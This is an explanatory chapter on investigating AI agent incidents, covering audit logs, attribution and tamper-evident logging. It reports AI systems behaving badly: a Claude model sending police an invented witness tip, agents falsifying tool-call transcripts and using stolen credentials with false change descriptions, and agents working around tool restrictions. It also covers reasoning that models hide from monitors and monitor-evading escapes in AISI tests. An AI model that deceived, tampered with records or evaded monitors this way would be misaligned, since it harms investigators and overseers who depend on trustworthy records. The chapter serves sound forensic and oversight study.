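In the Philadelphia case, the police had a record of the event for months without knowing that anything was wrong. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented statement about an unsolved murder to a police website. Anthropic had told it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the statement, in which the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

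The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If these dates are right, detection took 72 days and notification another nine.

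Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police found the submission in their records after Anthropic told them about it. They probably could not have attributed it alone, because a detective reading the tip would have looked for a human witness and had little reason to suspect a software test. Anthropic held the evidence identifying the author, but nobody there had noticed the submission. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the victim noticed the harm and started an investigation that could later be completed with the developer's records.

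The causes are easier to establish than in the Hugging Face case. Anthropic's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and destructive submissions, among other things, but did not prohibit filling in and sending a form. Claude invented the statement. Anthropic trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, so no other operator or user shares the responsibility.

Intent is less clear. The known facts fit a model filling in a form as an example task at least as well as they fit an attempt to mislead detectives. Either way, a false witness statement puts misleading evidence into a murder investigation, which is the effect a forger might want. "Counter-forensic effect", the term for harm to evidence without a proven motive, therefore fits better than "anti-forensics".

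The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). The others involved Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to control a server, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on its web-reading tool. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. It describes the real-world impact as minimal, and says it notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes it hard for outsiders to compare Anthropic's account with the victims' records.

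As with the police tip, there was a long delay before Anthropic found one of the break-ins that occurred during security tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff found a fourth, from January, only in August, when they were assembling transcripts for METR and discovered a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The reliability of a developer's statement that it has found no incidents therefore depends on how thorough its search was.

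### Did an agent mean to conceal something?

A missing record is the weakest evidence of intent to conceal. In the Hugging Face investigation, routine resets of the agents' computing environments removed parts of many transcripts. Some agents also tried to trigger a reset, which would have erased the record of their recent activity, but Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they succeeded. An investigator who saw only the gap could not tell a routine reset from a deliberate one. OpenAI's timeline also records a clean-up on 19 July, 26 minutes before staff began stopping the test, in which some of the agents' creations disappeared from its systems. The entry does not record who deleted them or why.

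An agent's failure to report an incident is similarly ambiguous. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) notes that only a handful of the 1,200 or so agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. This is worrying, but an agent might also stay silent because nobody had told it to report or given it a clear way to do so.

Choosing a service that hides activity is slightly better evidence. Somebody who registers with a self-deleting inbox may want the messages to vanish, but an agent that needs an email address to open an account might take whichever inbox is easiest to get, and self-deletion could be the provider's default. It would help to know whether the agent rejected an equally convenient inbox that kept its messages, or changed a setting to delete them, but public data on the Australian case doesn't show either.

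Written reasoning can be much stronger evidence. The Hugging Face agents had found a forbidden shortcut to the answers in their tests, and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts for it. Many discussed ways to falsify or delete the record. One considered deleting some files and wrote, "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps." This shows that the agent was thinking about what the scorer would see when it considered the deletion, which nobody could have established from missing files alone.

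Such reasoning may not match the process that actually produced the behaviour, as research on other models has found. Two things make it more credible here. The agents appeared to assume that the scorer would not see their reasoning, so they had little incentive to write a misleading version of it. Their actions also agreed with it, since they developed and tested methods of falsifying transcripts, and some of the agents crashed their own runs in the process. A habit of tidying up would hardly explain experiments that costly. (How far the surviving transcripts can be trusted is a separate problem.)

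The agents' interest in erasure also seems to have depended on having something to hide. Agents that had seen a forbidden answer called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to find it in their transcripts, and they were often very interested in altering past entries. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents' mistaken belief in it could still have been a motive. To test this, investigators would need to know how often agents that had not seen an answer tried to alter past entries.

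Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in altering transcripts among at least 20% of the agents they studied. Looser criteria that included other ways of tampering with the scorer gave about 50%. It would be wrong to attribute an intention to tamper to all 1,200 agents just because some of them wrote about it.

Both OpenAI and the outside investigators concluded that the agents tried to alter transcripts to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It still seems fair to call the attempts anti-forensics, because the agents expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and tried to corrupt the evidence for it. A falsified transcript would also mislead a human investigator. At least one agent also used stolen credentials to propose a change to a private Hugging Face code project, and gave the change a false, innocuous description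 that only made sense if someone else would read it.

The natural next step would be to rerun the agent with and without a forbidden answer to hide, as suggested for the agent that deleted its working folder. Wijk and colleagues could not do this with the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and blocked access even for its own researchers. Tests on other models are a poor substitute. Anthropic's published case studies of agents altering records and hiding changes to code show that models can behave this way, but not why a particular agent did so in July.

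OpenAI sensibly put the model in restricted storage to prevent further harm, but this means that for now nobody can run the best experiment on its intentions. OpenAI did not destroy the model, so someone could still run that experiment later in a properly isolated environment.

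## AI in the hands of investigators

Investigators can use the same AI models as suspects, a fact usually left out of the argument that AI will make investigations harder. They have an advantage because someone hiding an act has to deal with every trace of it, while an investigator may need only one or two. But they also have the disadvantage of having to be able to defend their conclusions. No published experiment seems to have measured which side gains more from AI, so the evidence comes from real investigations and tests of particular tasks.

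### The Hugging Face log

Hugging Face used AI from the start of its July 2026 investigation. Language models were already sorting its security alerts, and the company detected the break-in by connecting alerts the models had flagged. It then ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days.

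The company made that estimate itself and published no count of the agents' mistakes, but the estimate is easy to believe. Speed also helps preserve evidence, since other companies may be deleting their logs in the meantime. However, the task was easier than many because the log consisted of the intruder's actions, so the agents didn't have to find a few suspicious events among millions of innocent ones. They also didn't solve the attribution problem, which required a comparison with OpenAI's records.

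### When the model refuses

Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial services. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own computers. The company advises others to choose and vet such a model before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

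Safeguards against cyber misuse also interfered with the analysis that Wijk and colleagues did inside OpenAI, until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. They describe this access as crucial. A provider can therefore lift the restriction for investigators it trusts, but a small company that discovers a break-in outside business hours may not have anyone to ask.

Confidentiality is another reason to run a model in-house. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners who turn evidence of attacks into warnings for other organisations. Only three used language models for this work, and 13 named data privacy as an obstacle to using AI. Even using a hosted model to remove sensitive details from an incident report discloses those details to the provider.

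### How well do models read logs?

Vasan and colleagues also tested GLM 5.2 alongside Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They ran malware samples on isolated, monitored computers and gave the models 45 of the resulting reports, which they had held back for the final test. The models had to pick out indicators, which are files, network addresses and other traces that reveal the malware. Two analysts had independently worked out the correct answers and then settled their disagreements. For comparison, the researchers applied two simple rules. One listed everything in the report, and the other listed everything the malware had created or changed.

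| Method | Correct indicators found, out of 1,472 | False indicators reported | Share of reported indicators that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report everything | 1,472 | 15,019 | 9% |
| Report what the malware created or changed | 1,472 | 2,115 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 365 | 105 | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 363 | 145 | 71% |
| GLM 5.2 | 461 | 451 | 51% |

The models spared a reviewer thousands of false leads but missed about 70 to 75% of the real indicators. That percentage somewhat exaggerates the loss, because many indicators were nearly identical file paths produced by a single behaviour. It is more worrying that the models tended to choose items that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking ones, because models that judge by appearance will do worst on evidence that somebody has made to look normal. All three missed masquerading, in which malware passes itself off as something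 legitimate, although the analysts had found it in 21 reports.

Suppose a clean-up leaves four traces, and a model has an independent 28% chance of spotting each one. Its chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.72⁴, or about 73%. If only one trace survives, the chance is 28%. The real chances may well be lower, since the traces that survive a clean-up are probably the inconspicuous ones. Running the same model again won't help much if it misses the same kind of trace every time.

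The models also asserted connections that the evidence did not support. In a separate test, they had to link each program to the techniques an intruder had used it for and to the files that identified it. GLM 5.2 asserted 73 links, of which 38 were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 asserted 48, of which 34 were correct. An investigator can't tell from the output which links are wrong.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, found errors in the opposite direction. They tested five models on 51 log excerpts, 15 of them harmless. The models had to judge whether an alert was genuine, and to find data theft, spread to other machines, and ways for the attacker to get back in later. Several did well on data theft, but on the other tasks they often mistook harmless activity for an attack, apparently because they were oversensitive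 to odd names and to programs doing a lot at once. When they correctly identified an attack, their explanations were mostly accurate.

The two results are compatible because the studies set different tasks. Models listed too few traces when Vasan and colleagues asked for those left by known malware, and gave too many false positives when Anand and colleagues asked whether an attack had happened at all.

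False alarms matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a firm divides a month of logs into 2,000 segments, ten of which contain an intruder's actions. A model flags nine of the ten, along with 10% of the 1,990 harmless segments. Only nine of the 208 flagged segments, about 4%, are real. The model still cuts the reading by about 90%, which is a large gain if a person reads all 208, but it would be dangerous for the firm to act on the flagged segments without reading them.

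### Linking an attack to a known group

Analysts often compare an intruder's techniques with published profiles of known groups. Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) tried to automate this in *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*. They collected 727 documents about 29 groups. Their software converted each passage into numbers that represent its meaning and matched it to the most similar technique in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. It then ranked the 29 groups by how well their usual techniques fitted a new document.

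The best version ranked the correct group 7.55th on average, whereas random guessing would average 15th. Much of the improvement came from knowing which groups appear most often in the documents. Without that information, the average was 10.68. Using frequency is reasonable, but it makes a rarely reported group harder to identify. Ranking by frequency alone would presumably also beat random guessing, but the results don't include that comparison.

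In a 2025 study, Guru and colleagues separately asked GPT-4 to list each group's techniques from the same kind of document. Only 39% of the techniques listed by either GPT-4 or humans appeared on both lists. GPT-4 had also been told the group's name, so it might have been relying on what it already knew about the group instead of the document. The study concludes that such tools can support a decision but should not make it.

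Newer models are surely better readers than GPT-4, which is long out of date, but they can't find distinctions that don't exist. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) combined two public databases covering 807 groups and added details from the underlying reports. Even then, 64% of the groups had no technique, program or exploited vulnerability unique to them. This count doesn't cover combinations of common behaviours, which might still be distinctive. On the other hand, some behaviours counted as unique will stop being unique when somebody reports them elsewhere.

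Saha and colleagues found that Lazarus, the group that Olympic Destroyer's makers imitated, had 92 recorded techniques in ATT&CK, more than any other group. It was also one of the two groups that the automated ranking handled worst, because its techniques were so varied and so similar to those of other groups.

Imitation weakens such profiles further. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors from security companies, reports that AI agents imitating known groups matched those groups' documented profiles with 55–80% precision.

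### Identifying an author

AI looks more impressive at recognising who wrote something. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews several experiments. In one, a method based on language models picked the right author of online reviews and blogs from ten candidates about 85% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another method, given only one code sample from each of hundreds of programmers, identified who wrote a piece of code about two-thirds of the time. A third distinguished code written by closely related AI models, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, with more than 97% accuracy.

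Cebrian and colleagues proved that identifying a model can be impossible, but the last result suggests that it can work when the output is ordinary, the list of candidates is short, and no adversary has arranged the evidence.

When the candidates are people, the weak point is often the list itself, which may leave out the real author. If a firm receives an anonymous threat and compares it with ten employees' emails, a program that has to choose one of the ten will name an employee even if a customer wrote the threat. Even if the list were always complete, a program with 85% accuracy would name the wrong person in about 15 of every 100 cases.

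Accuracy also varies with the material. In one comparison that Mikros cites, the same authors wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution worked significantly better in English. AI-text detectors have high false-positive rates for people writing in English as a second language. US federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, but an error rate measured on film reviews is a poor guide to the error rate on ransom notes.

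Writing style can still help investigators identify an author, even though AI can imitate it. In several studies, researchers could distinguish a model's imitations of an author from the author's real work, although newer models came closer to human writing. A threat that the sender drafted and a model then polished may be harder to attribute, since it is partly the work of both.

### Agents investigating agents

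For their independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided this model use, worth an estimated $400,000, for free. They write that a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

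The agents also made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the cases in which agents had successfully altered parts of their own transcripts. The investigators came across examples during follow-up analysis and then added a search for tampering, which led them to at least 96 cases. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors.

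The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which biased some of their errors in that agent's favor. One described a code change that an agent had proposed using stolen credentials and a false, harmless-looking description, but did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent running the same model review the incident, it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents had approved the change.

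The analysis agents may have misled the investigators on purpose. The investigators relied partly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident. They found no specific case of it lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would reduce this risk, if the company holding them allowed it.

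The next limit was how much people could read. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran twelve searches for particular behaviours across all the transcripts, but they had no time to absorb much of the final analysis for three of these searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks.

### Evidence that misleads the model

Content that someone put in the evidence can also cause an analysis agent to make mistakes. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* shows that the same evidence can appear differently to software tools, human examiners and AI models, so it can mislead a model without the examiner noticing.

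Human review is the obvious safeguard, but it fails if the examiner reads only the model's summary. People also tend to check an automated result less carefully than their own work. The paper therefore proposes several technical measures:

- Give the model as few powers as possible. It should have read-only access to the evidence, a single folder for its notes and no internet connection.
- Have the software label everything from the case as third-party material, so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions from the examiner.
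- Before loading any evidence, test whether a harmless planted instruction can steer the system, and keep testing during the case.
- Let the model examine original items, such as pictures, instead of relying on text about them.

The researchers tested only the last of these, and it worked for one of the two models they tried. Restricting what the model can do protects the examiner's computer, but a model that can only read can still reach a false conclusion. Protecting the conclusion requires a check that doesn't go through the model, such as an ordinary forensic program or another company's records. The paper recommends treating a model's output as "a hypothesis to verify rather than a finding to report".

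### What to delegate

A task is a good candidate for AI if a person can easily check the answer. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 random messages that agents had sent and asked an analysis agent to find where each had been written. It located the exact action for 93, and anyone could check a match by opening the transcript. Most actions lacked timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when they occurred. When they tested their method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. The test also showed that estimates near the start or end of a transcript were less reliable.

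AI has most clearly helped investigators build timelines, find passages, translate messages and draft lists of possible indicators. It helps more when more records survive.

Checking what a model has left out is much harder. Suppose a model sets aside a million log entries as irrelevant, and a person reads 300 of them at random and finds nothing. The person can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries matter, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. But 1% of a million is 10,000, and if a single entry would decide the case, the sample would almost certainly miss it. Somebody who understands the case has to work out what that entry would look like and search for it. In the Lyon case, that would mean knowing that the firm's transcript ought to contain a sign-in at 14:32.

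People also need to make the judgements that can't be checked against a known answer, such as whether a gap in the records is suspicious, whether an agent meant to deceive and whether a named person is responsible. Investigators may benefit from using a model to suggest candidates and produce arguments against the one they favour. But the person who signs the report must be able to explain, without citing the model's conclusion, why the evidence points to one candidate over another.

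## What an agent's audit log can and cannot establish

Suppose the engineering firm in the Lyon case hands over its agent's log, which contains the line "14:32, released 12 rooms, success". Someone may have edited that line since, or deleted the one before it. The harness may have recorded the event incorrectly. The line may also be unclear about who acted or what "released" means. Any one of these faults can mislead an investigator, even if the log has none of the others.

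### Five properties of a record

| Property | What it requires | How the Lyon log could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The record is the same as when the harness wrote it | A manager later changes "12 rooms" to "2 rooms" |
| Completeness | Every event that should be in the record is there | The log contains the release but not the sign-in before it |
| Truthfulness at source | The entry was correct when the harness wrote it | A bug makes the harness write "failed", although the agent released the rooms |
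| Reliable link to an identity | The record shows who or what acted | The entry names the contractor, who left last year |
| Intelligibility | A reader can work out what happened | The entry reads "op 7, obj 4471, rc 0", and nobody at the firm remembers the codes |

Integrity is the easiest of the five to check, because a hash taken early will reveal any later change. But the hash doesn't show whether the entries were true when they were written. Completeness is harder to check, since the investigator has to know what ought to be in the log. If the harness numbers its entries, a deleted entry leaves a gap, but an event that the harness never recorded doesn't.

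An investigator also needs to know whether a wrong entry was false when the harness wrote it or became false through a later change. Suppose the wholesaler's log shows 12 released rooms and the firm's log shows two. The disagreement alone doesn't show which happened. If the firm's software hashed the log at 14:33 and sent the hash to somebody outside the firm, the investigator can hash the current file and compare the results. If they match, the error was already there at 14:33, and the investigator should examine the harness, the tools and what the agent did during the run. If they don't, the file changed later, and the investigator should find out who had access to it and whether the disk was faulty. Without the early hash, the manager and the bug both remain possible explanations.

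### What the log should contain

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators by default keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. For the model, this means its standing instructions, the user's request, any outside material it read, its written reasoning and its actions. Each record should include the time, the location, anonymised codes for the user and session, and the identity of the component that produced it.

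Pirch and colleagues list further events a designer could easily overlook, such as messages the harness rejected, permission checks, the use of stored logins, changes to the agent's memory and the installation of add-ons. Rejected attempts can be revealing. If the Lyon agent had tried five old accounts before the contractor's worked, a log of only successful actions would show one sign-in, which would look like an accident. Recording any plans an agent wrote down and then dropped would also help.

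EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates what is lost without such detail. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the weakness in 2025 and Microsoft fixed it. Ezell and colleagues note that the public accounts describe what happened but not why the assistant followed the instructions. It may have mistaken them for the user's own, or it may have identified them as suspicious and followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning. Microsoft's record of changes to its defences would help show whether the fix addressed the cause.

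Ezell and colleagues also want records of each tool the agent used and how it got access. It might have used the user's login, the developer's login or an account it created itself, or the tool might not have required a login. This information is missing in the Lyon case, where nobody can say how the agent got the contractor's password. They would also record the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent used it. With similar records from the wholesaler's system, an investigator could see which reservations changed.

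Someone who wants to rerun the agent needs the exact model version and its settings, including the random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices). Even then, the rerun may go differently if a website the agent visited has changed.

A log this full will contain private messages, and possibly passwords. Ezell and colleagues therefore suggest that incident reports include only redacted or non-sensitive parts, while the developer or operator keeps the rest for investigators who need it. This is sensible, but readers of a redacted log have to trust whoever decided what to leave out. Marking each omission would at least keep them from mistaking a redaction for a period when nothing happened.

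### Who writes the record

A record's reliability depends heavily on what wrote it and on who could change it.

| Writer | What the record shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its final report or notes | What it was trying to do, in plain language | It may be wrong or leave things out |
| The harness, in the transcript | How the request, the reasoning and the tool calls fit together | The agent's own tools may be able to interfere with it |
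| The operating system and network equipment | Which programs ran, which files changed and which computers they contacted | It rarely shows the purpose of an action |
| Outside services | What changed in their own systems | They see only their part, often under an account name |

An agent's final report is the easiest record to read but the weakest evidence. If the Lyon agent reported "I found a room for two nights", the statement would be true but leave out everything the investigator wants to know.

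The harness's transcript is much fuller, but the agent may still be able to reach it. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents of the kind they studied kept a simple log file, which malicious add-ons or tools could overwrite. In their tests, tampering succeeded on three of four popular open-source agents. The tests mostly used the recommended default settings and allowed up to three attempts, so a carefully configured agent might do better, but many users will never change the defaults.

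Pirch and colleagues took their measurements by monitoring events from inside the operating system's kernel instead of relying on the agents' reports. They did this partly because an agent's later actions might undo the effect they were looking for. A monitor that follows one program can miss what other programs do on its behalf, so they extended theirs to cover those programs too.

Records closer to the model explain more, but they are usually easier for the agent to influence. The firm's network equipment might show that its server contacted the browser company at 14:32, but not that the agent was looking for a bed for an employee during a trade fair. An investigator therefore needs the transcript to explain the connection and the network record to check that explanation.

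Agreement between two records is worth little if both come from the same place. The agent's final report and the transcript pass through the same harness, so a fault there can affect both. The wholesaler's log is a better check because neither the agent's tools nor the firm can normally write to it. (In this case the agent had signed in to the wholesaler's system, so the investigator should also ask what the contractor's account allowed it to change.)

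Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident could edit or delete the log files in their own working environments, but correctly concluded that these were copies and that OpenAI's real record was elsewhere. An investigator with access only to those environments might have thought the evidence was lost, although the transcripts still existed.

### How reliable were the Hugging Face transcripts?

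Wijk and colleagues described the quality of their evidence in unusual detail. They had about 1,300 transcripts in two overlapping sets. OpenAI found the first set, of about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a reasonable way to study an attack, but it can miss agents that did nothing conspicuous, so it is poorly suited to counting participants. For the investigators' third visit, OpenAI supplied the second set, 1,196 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators substantially revised their report as they received more data.

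Wijk and colleagues traced a random sample of the board's messages back to the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it. The difference arose because most transcripts lacked a small amount of activity, partly due to resets, and an unknown share ended too early.

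These figures cover only the main board. Agents also communicated through other channels, including outside services, but the investigators' searches suggested that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication.

If a log is missing less than a tenth of the activity, a conclusion such as "hundreds of agents took part" would hardly change. But the missing entries could matter a great deal for a question about a single agent, such as which agent first had a certain idea, because the decisive entry might be among them. The gaps also may not be random, because an environment is more likely to reset when something unusual happens, and some agents tried to cause resets.

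The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI stated that it could not reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators had to use estimates, which may be slightly wrong. Small errors barely affect the overall account, but a large one could make it impossible to match an action with the right entry in a victim's log. A harness that recorded the time of every action would have avoided the problem.

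The most serious fault was that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls that misstated what the agent had run or what the call returned. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the investigators found were small experiments like this one and were easy to spot.

These entries were already false when the harness wrote them. No one had to edit the finished transcript, so its hash would still have matched. However, the agents' preparations were also logged, and those entries can help an investigator identify the point after which a transcript is doubtful.

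The 7% figure is the share of transcripts with at least one known false entry. The share of entries that were false must be far smaller, because the transcripts were so long. But the figure includes only the falsifications that someone noticed. If the investigators found only half of the affected transcripts, the true share of transcripts would be about 15%. They looked for subtler falsification, and for agents that had falsified many tool calls in pursuit of a further goal, and found neither. They could not rule out having missed some, since a good falsification is designed to be hard to see.

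Some agents also had the goal of changing or removing entries already in their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues detected no case in which one succeeded, but they could not rule it out. Their searches are stronger evidence against widespread editing than against a single successful deletion, which might have removed the entries that would reveal it.

The same doubt applies to the message board. Agents had obtained administrator access to the service that stored it, and OpenAI collected the investigators' copy on 20 July, a week after the period under study ended. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed, and thought it unlikely that such changes had materially altered the copy. That judgement is reasonable, but it would be easier to accept if daily copies had been stored where the agents could not reach them.

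People can alter records too. OpenAI gave the investigators far more access than outsiders usually get, but they had to request data and could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators noticed no sign of redaction, and nothing in their account suggests that OpenAI withheld or changed anything. Still, a company's own statement is weaker evidence that its records are intact than an earlier copy or hash held by someone else.

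### Shared logins and invented names

A complete, unaltered and correct log can still fail to identify who acted. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them on the message board. After that, a sign-in with those credentials could have come from their owner, any agent that had read the message, or a stranger who had found them on the same web page. Hugging Face's log could correctly record which credentials were used without showing which of these had used them.

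Other records can help identify which agent acted. Suppose 40 agents share a password, and a website logs a sign-in with it at 09:15:20. From that log alone, any of the 40 could have signed in. If complete transcripts show that only three of them contacted the site within a minute of that time, only those three remain candidates. If the transcript times could be wrong by an hour, there may be 20 candidates. Inaccurate times and missing entries make it harder to identify an agent, even when every name in the log is correct.

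The agents also chose names for themselves on the board, which confused the investigators even though they had the agents' messages. Wijk and colleagues initially thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a large project. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to a later agent that had taken its name from the board's founder. Many messages were long strings of capital letters, abbreviations and task numbers, which the investigators found hard to interpret without a lot of context.

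A self-chosen name is only text, and another agent could use it. The investigators got much better evidence by tracing each message back to the transcript that contained the writing action. Operators can make this easier by giving every agent its own identifier and a short-lived login that records who authorised the task. The wholesaler would then have a better chance of seeing that a visitor was the engineering firm's agent. But this works only when an agent uses its own login. The Lyon agent used the contractor's, so the wholesaler would still have seen the contractor's name.

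### What written reasoning still reveals

Identifying which agent acted doesn't establish why it acted, and the model's written reasoning is often the only direct evidence of that. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes, such reasoning is adequate when a reader can use it to identify something important, such as whether an action will cause harm, even if the reasoning doesn't faithfully describe how the model reached its answer.

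This is a good argument for a monitor deciding whether to stop an agent, because a rough warning may be enough. It is weaker for an investigator judging intent after the event. If an agent deletes a file and writes that it needed the space, the investigator wants to know whether that was the real reason.

In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that this source of evidence might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that this evidence was weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), tracked several properties that help people oversee AI agents and found that many were declining, some faster than the researchers had expected.

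凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed problems of about six minutes. A model with this ability can probably also make a simple plan to hide a mistake without writing the plan down. A break-in is less comparable to a competition problem because it may require many steps and responses to unexpected events.

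This makes the absence of incriminating reasoning less informative. Suppose an agent that means to conceal something writes down its plan 90% of the time, and an innocent agent never writes such a plan. The investigator reads the transcript and finds no plan. That is certain if the agent is innocent and has a 10% chance if it is not, so the finding is ten times as likely with an innocent agent. If guilty agents write down their plans only 40% of the time, the chance of finding nothing rises to 60%, and the same finding is only about 1.7 times as likely with an innocent agent. (These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

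AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still found it very hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words of reasoning. These models were explicitly instructed to omit the content, and AISI gave no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use. An investigator can therefore probably trust a long stretch of reasoning more than a short note before a single action.

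Models may also write differently when they expect a reader. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. An investigator should therefore find out what the agent had been told about monitoring, which is another reason to keep its standing instructions in the log.

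A detailed log of an agent's actions can't fully replace a record of its reasoning. In another experiment, AISI told models to try to escape from simulated restricted environments while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the escapes that Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

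An investigator has advantages over that monitor, such as more time and access to other companies' records. Still, the result suggests that harmful actions can look ordinary in a log, particularly when they are simple. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as a way to track agents during use and to understand incidents afterwards, so the decline in oversight affects investigators too.

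Written reasoning is still useful evidence when it contains something incriminating. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported a marked decline in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. The company's agents had also tried to alter records of their own runs, but their reasoning was still transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. If the Lyon agent had written that the contractor no longer worked there but the password still worked, that would be strong evidence that it knew it was using someone else's access. If it hadn't mentioned the contractor, the investigator could not conclude that it didn't know.

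## How tamper-evident logging works

In the Lyon case, an early hash held outside the firm would expose a manager who later edited the log. But an agent adds entries constantly, and rehashing the whole file each time soon becomes slow. A mismatch also wouldn't show which entry had changed. Tamper-evident logs avoid both problems by linking many small hashes.

### Detecting a change and preventing it

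A tamper-evident log lets a checker detect changes but doesn't prevent them, whereas a tamper-resistant log makes changes difficult, usually with special hardware. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion requires a medium that can't be rewritten, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

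*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes modern equivalents in which the computer must wait for a separate device to store each entry before continuing. The waiting slows a busy machine, and the extra hardware makes such systems impractical on most rented cloud servers.

Append-only logging software adds entries at the end of a log and offers no way to change old ones. An administrator who controls the software or the disk can usually get around this restriction, and the file may look normal afterwards. Readers of a log with no other protection must therefore trust whoever runs it.

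### A chain of hashes

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Let H be a hash calculation such as SHA-256, *e*ᵢ the log's *i*th entry, and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value *h*₀, often just zeros, and the software computes a new value for each entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

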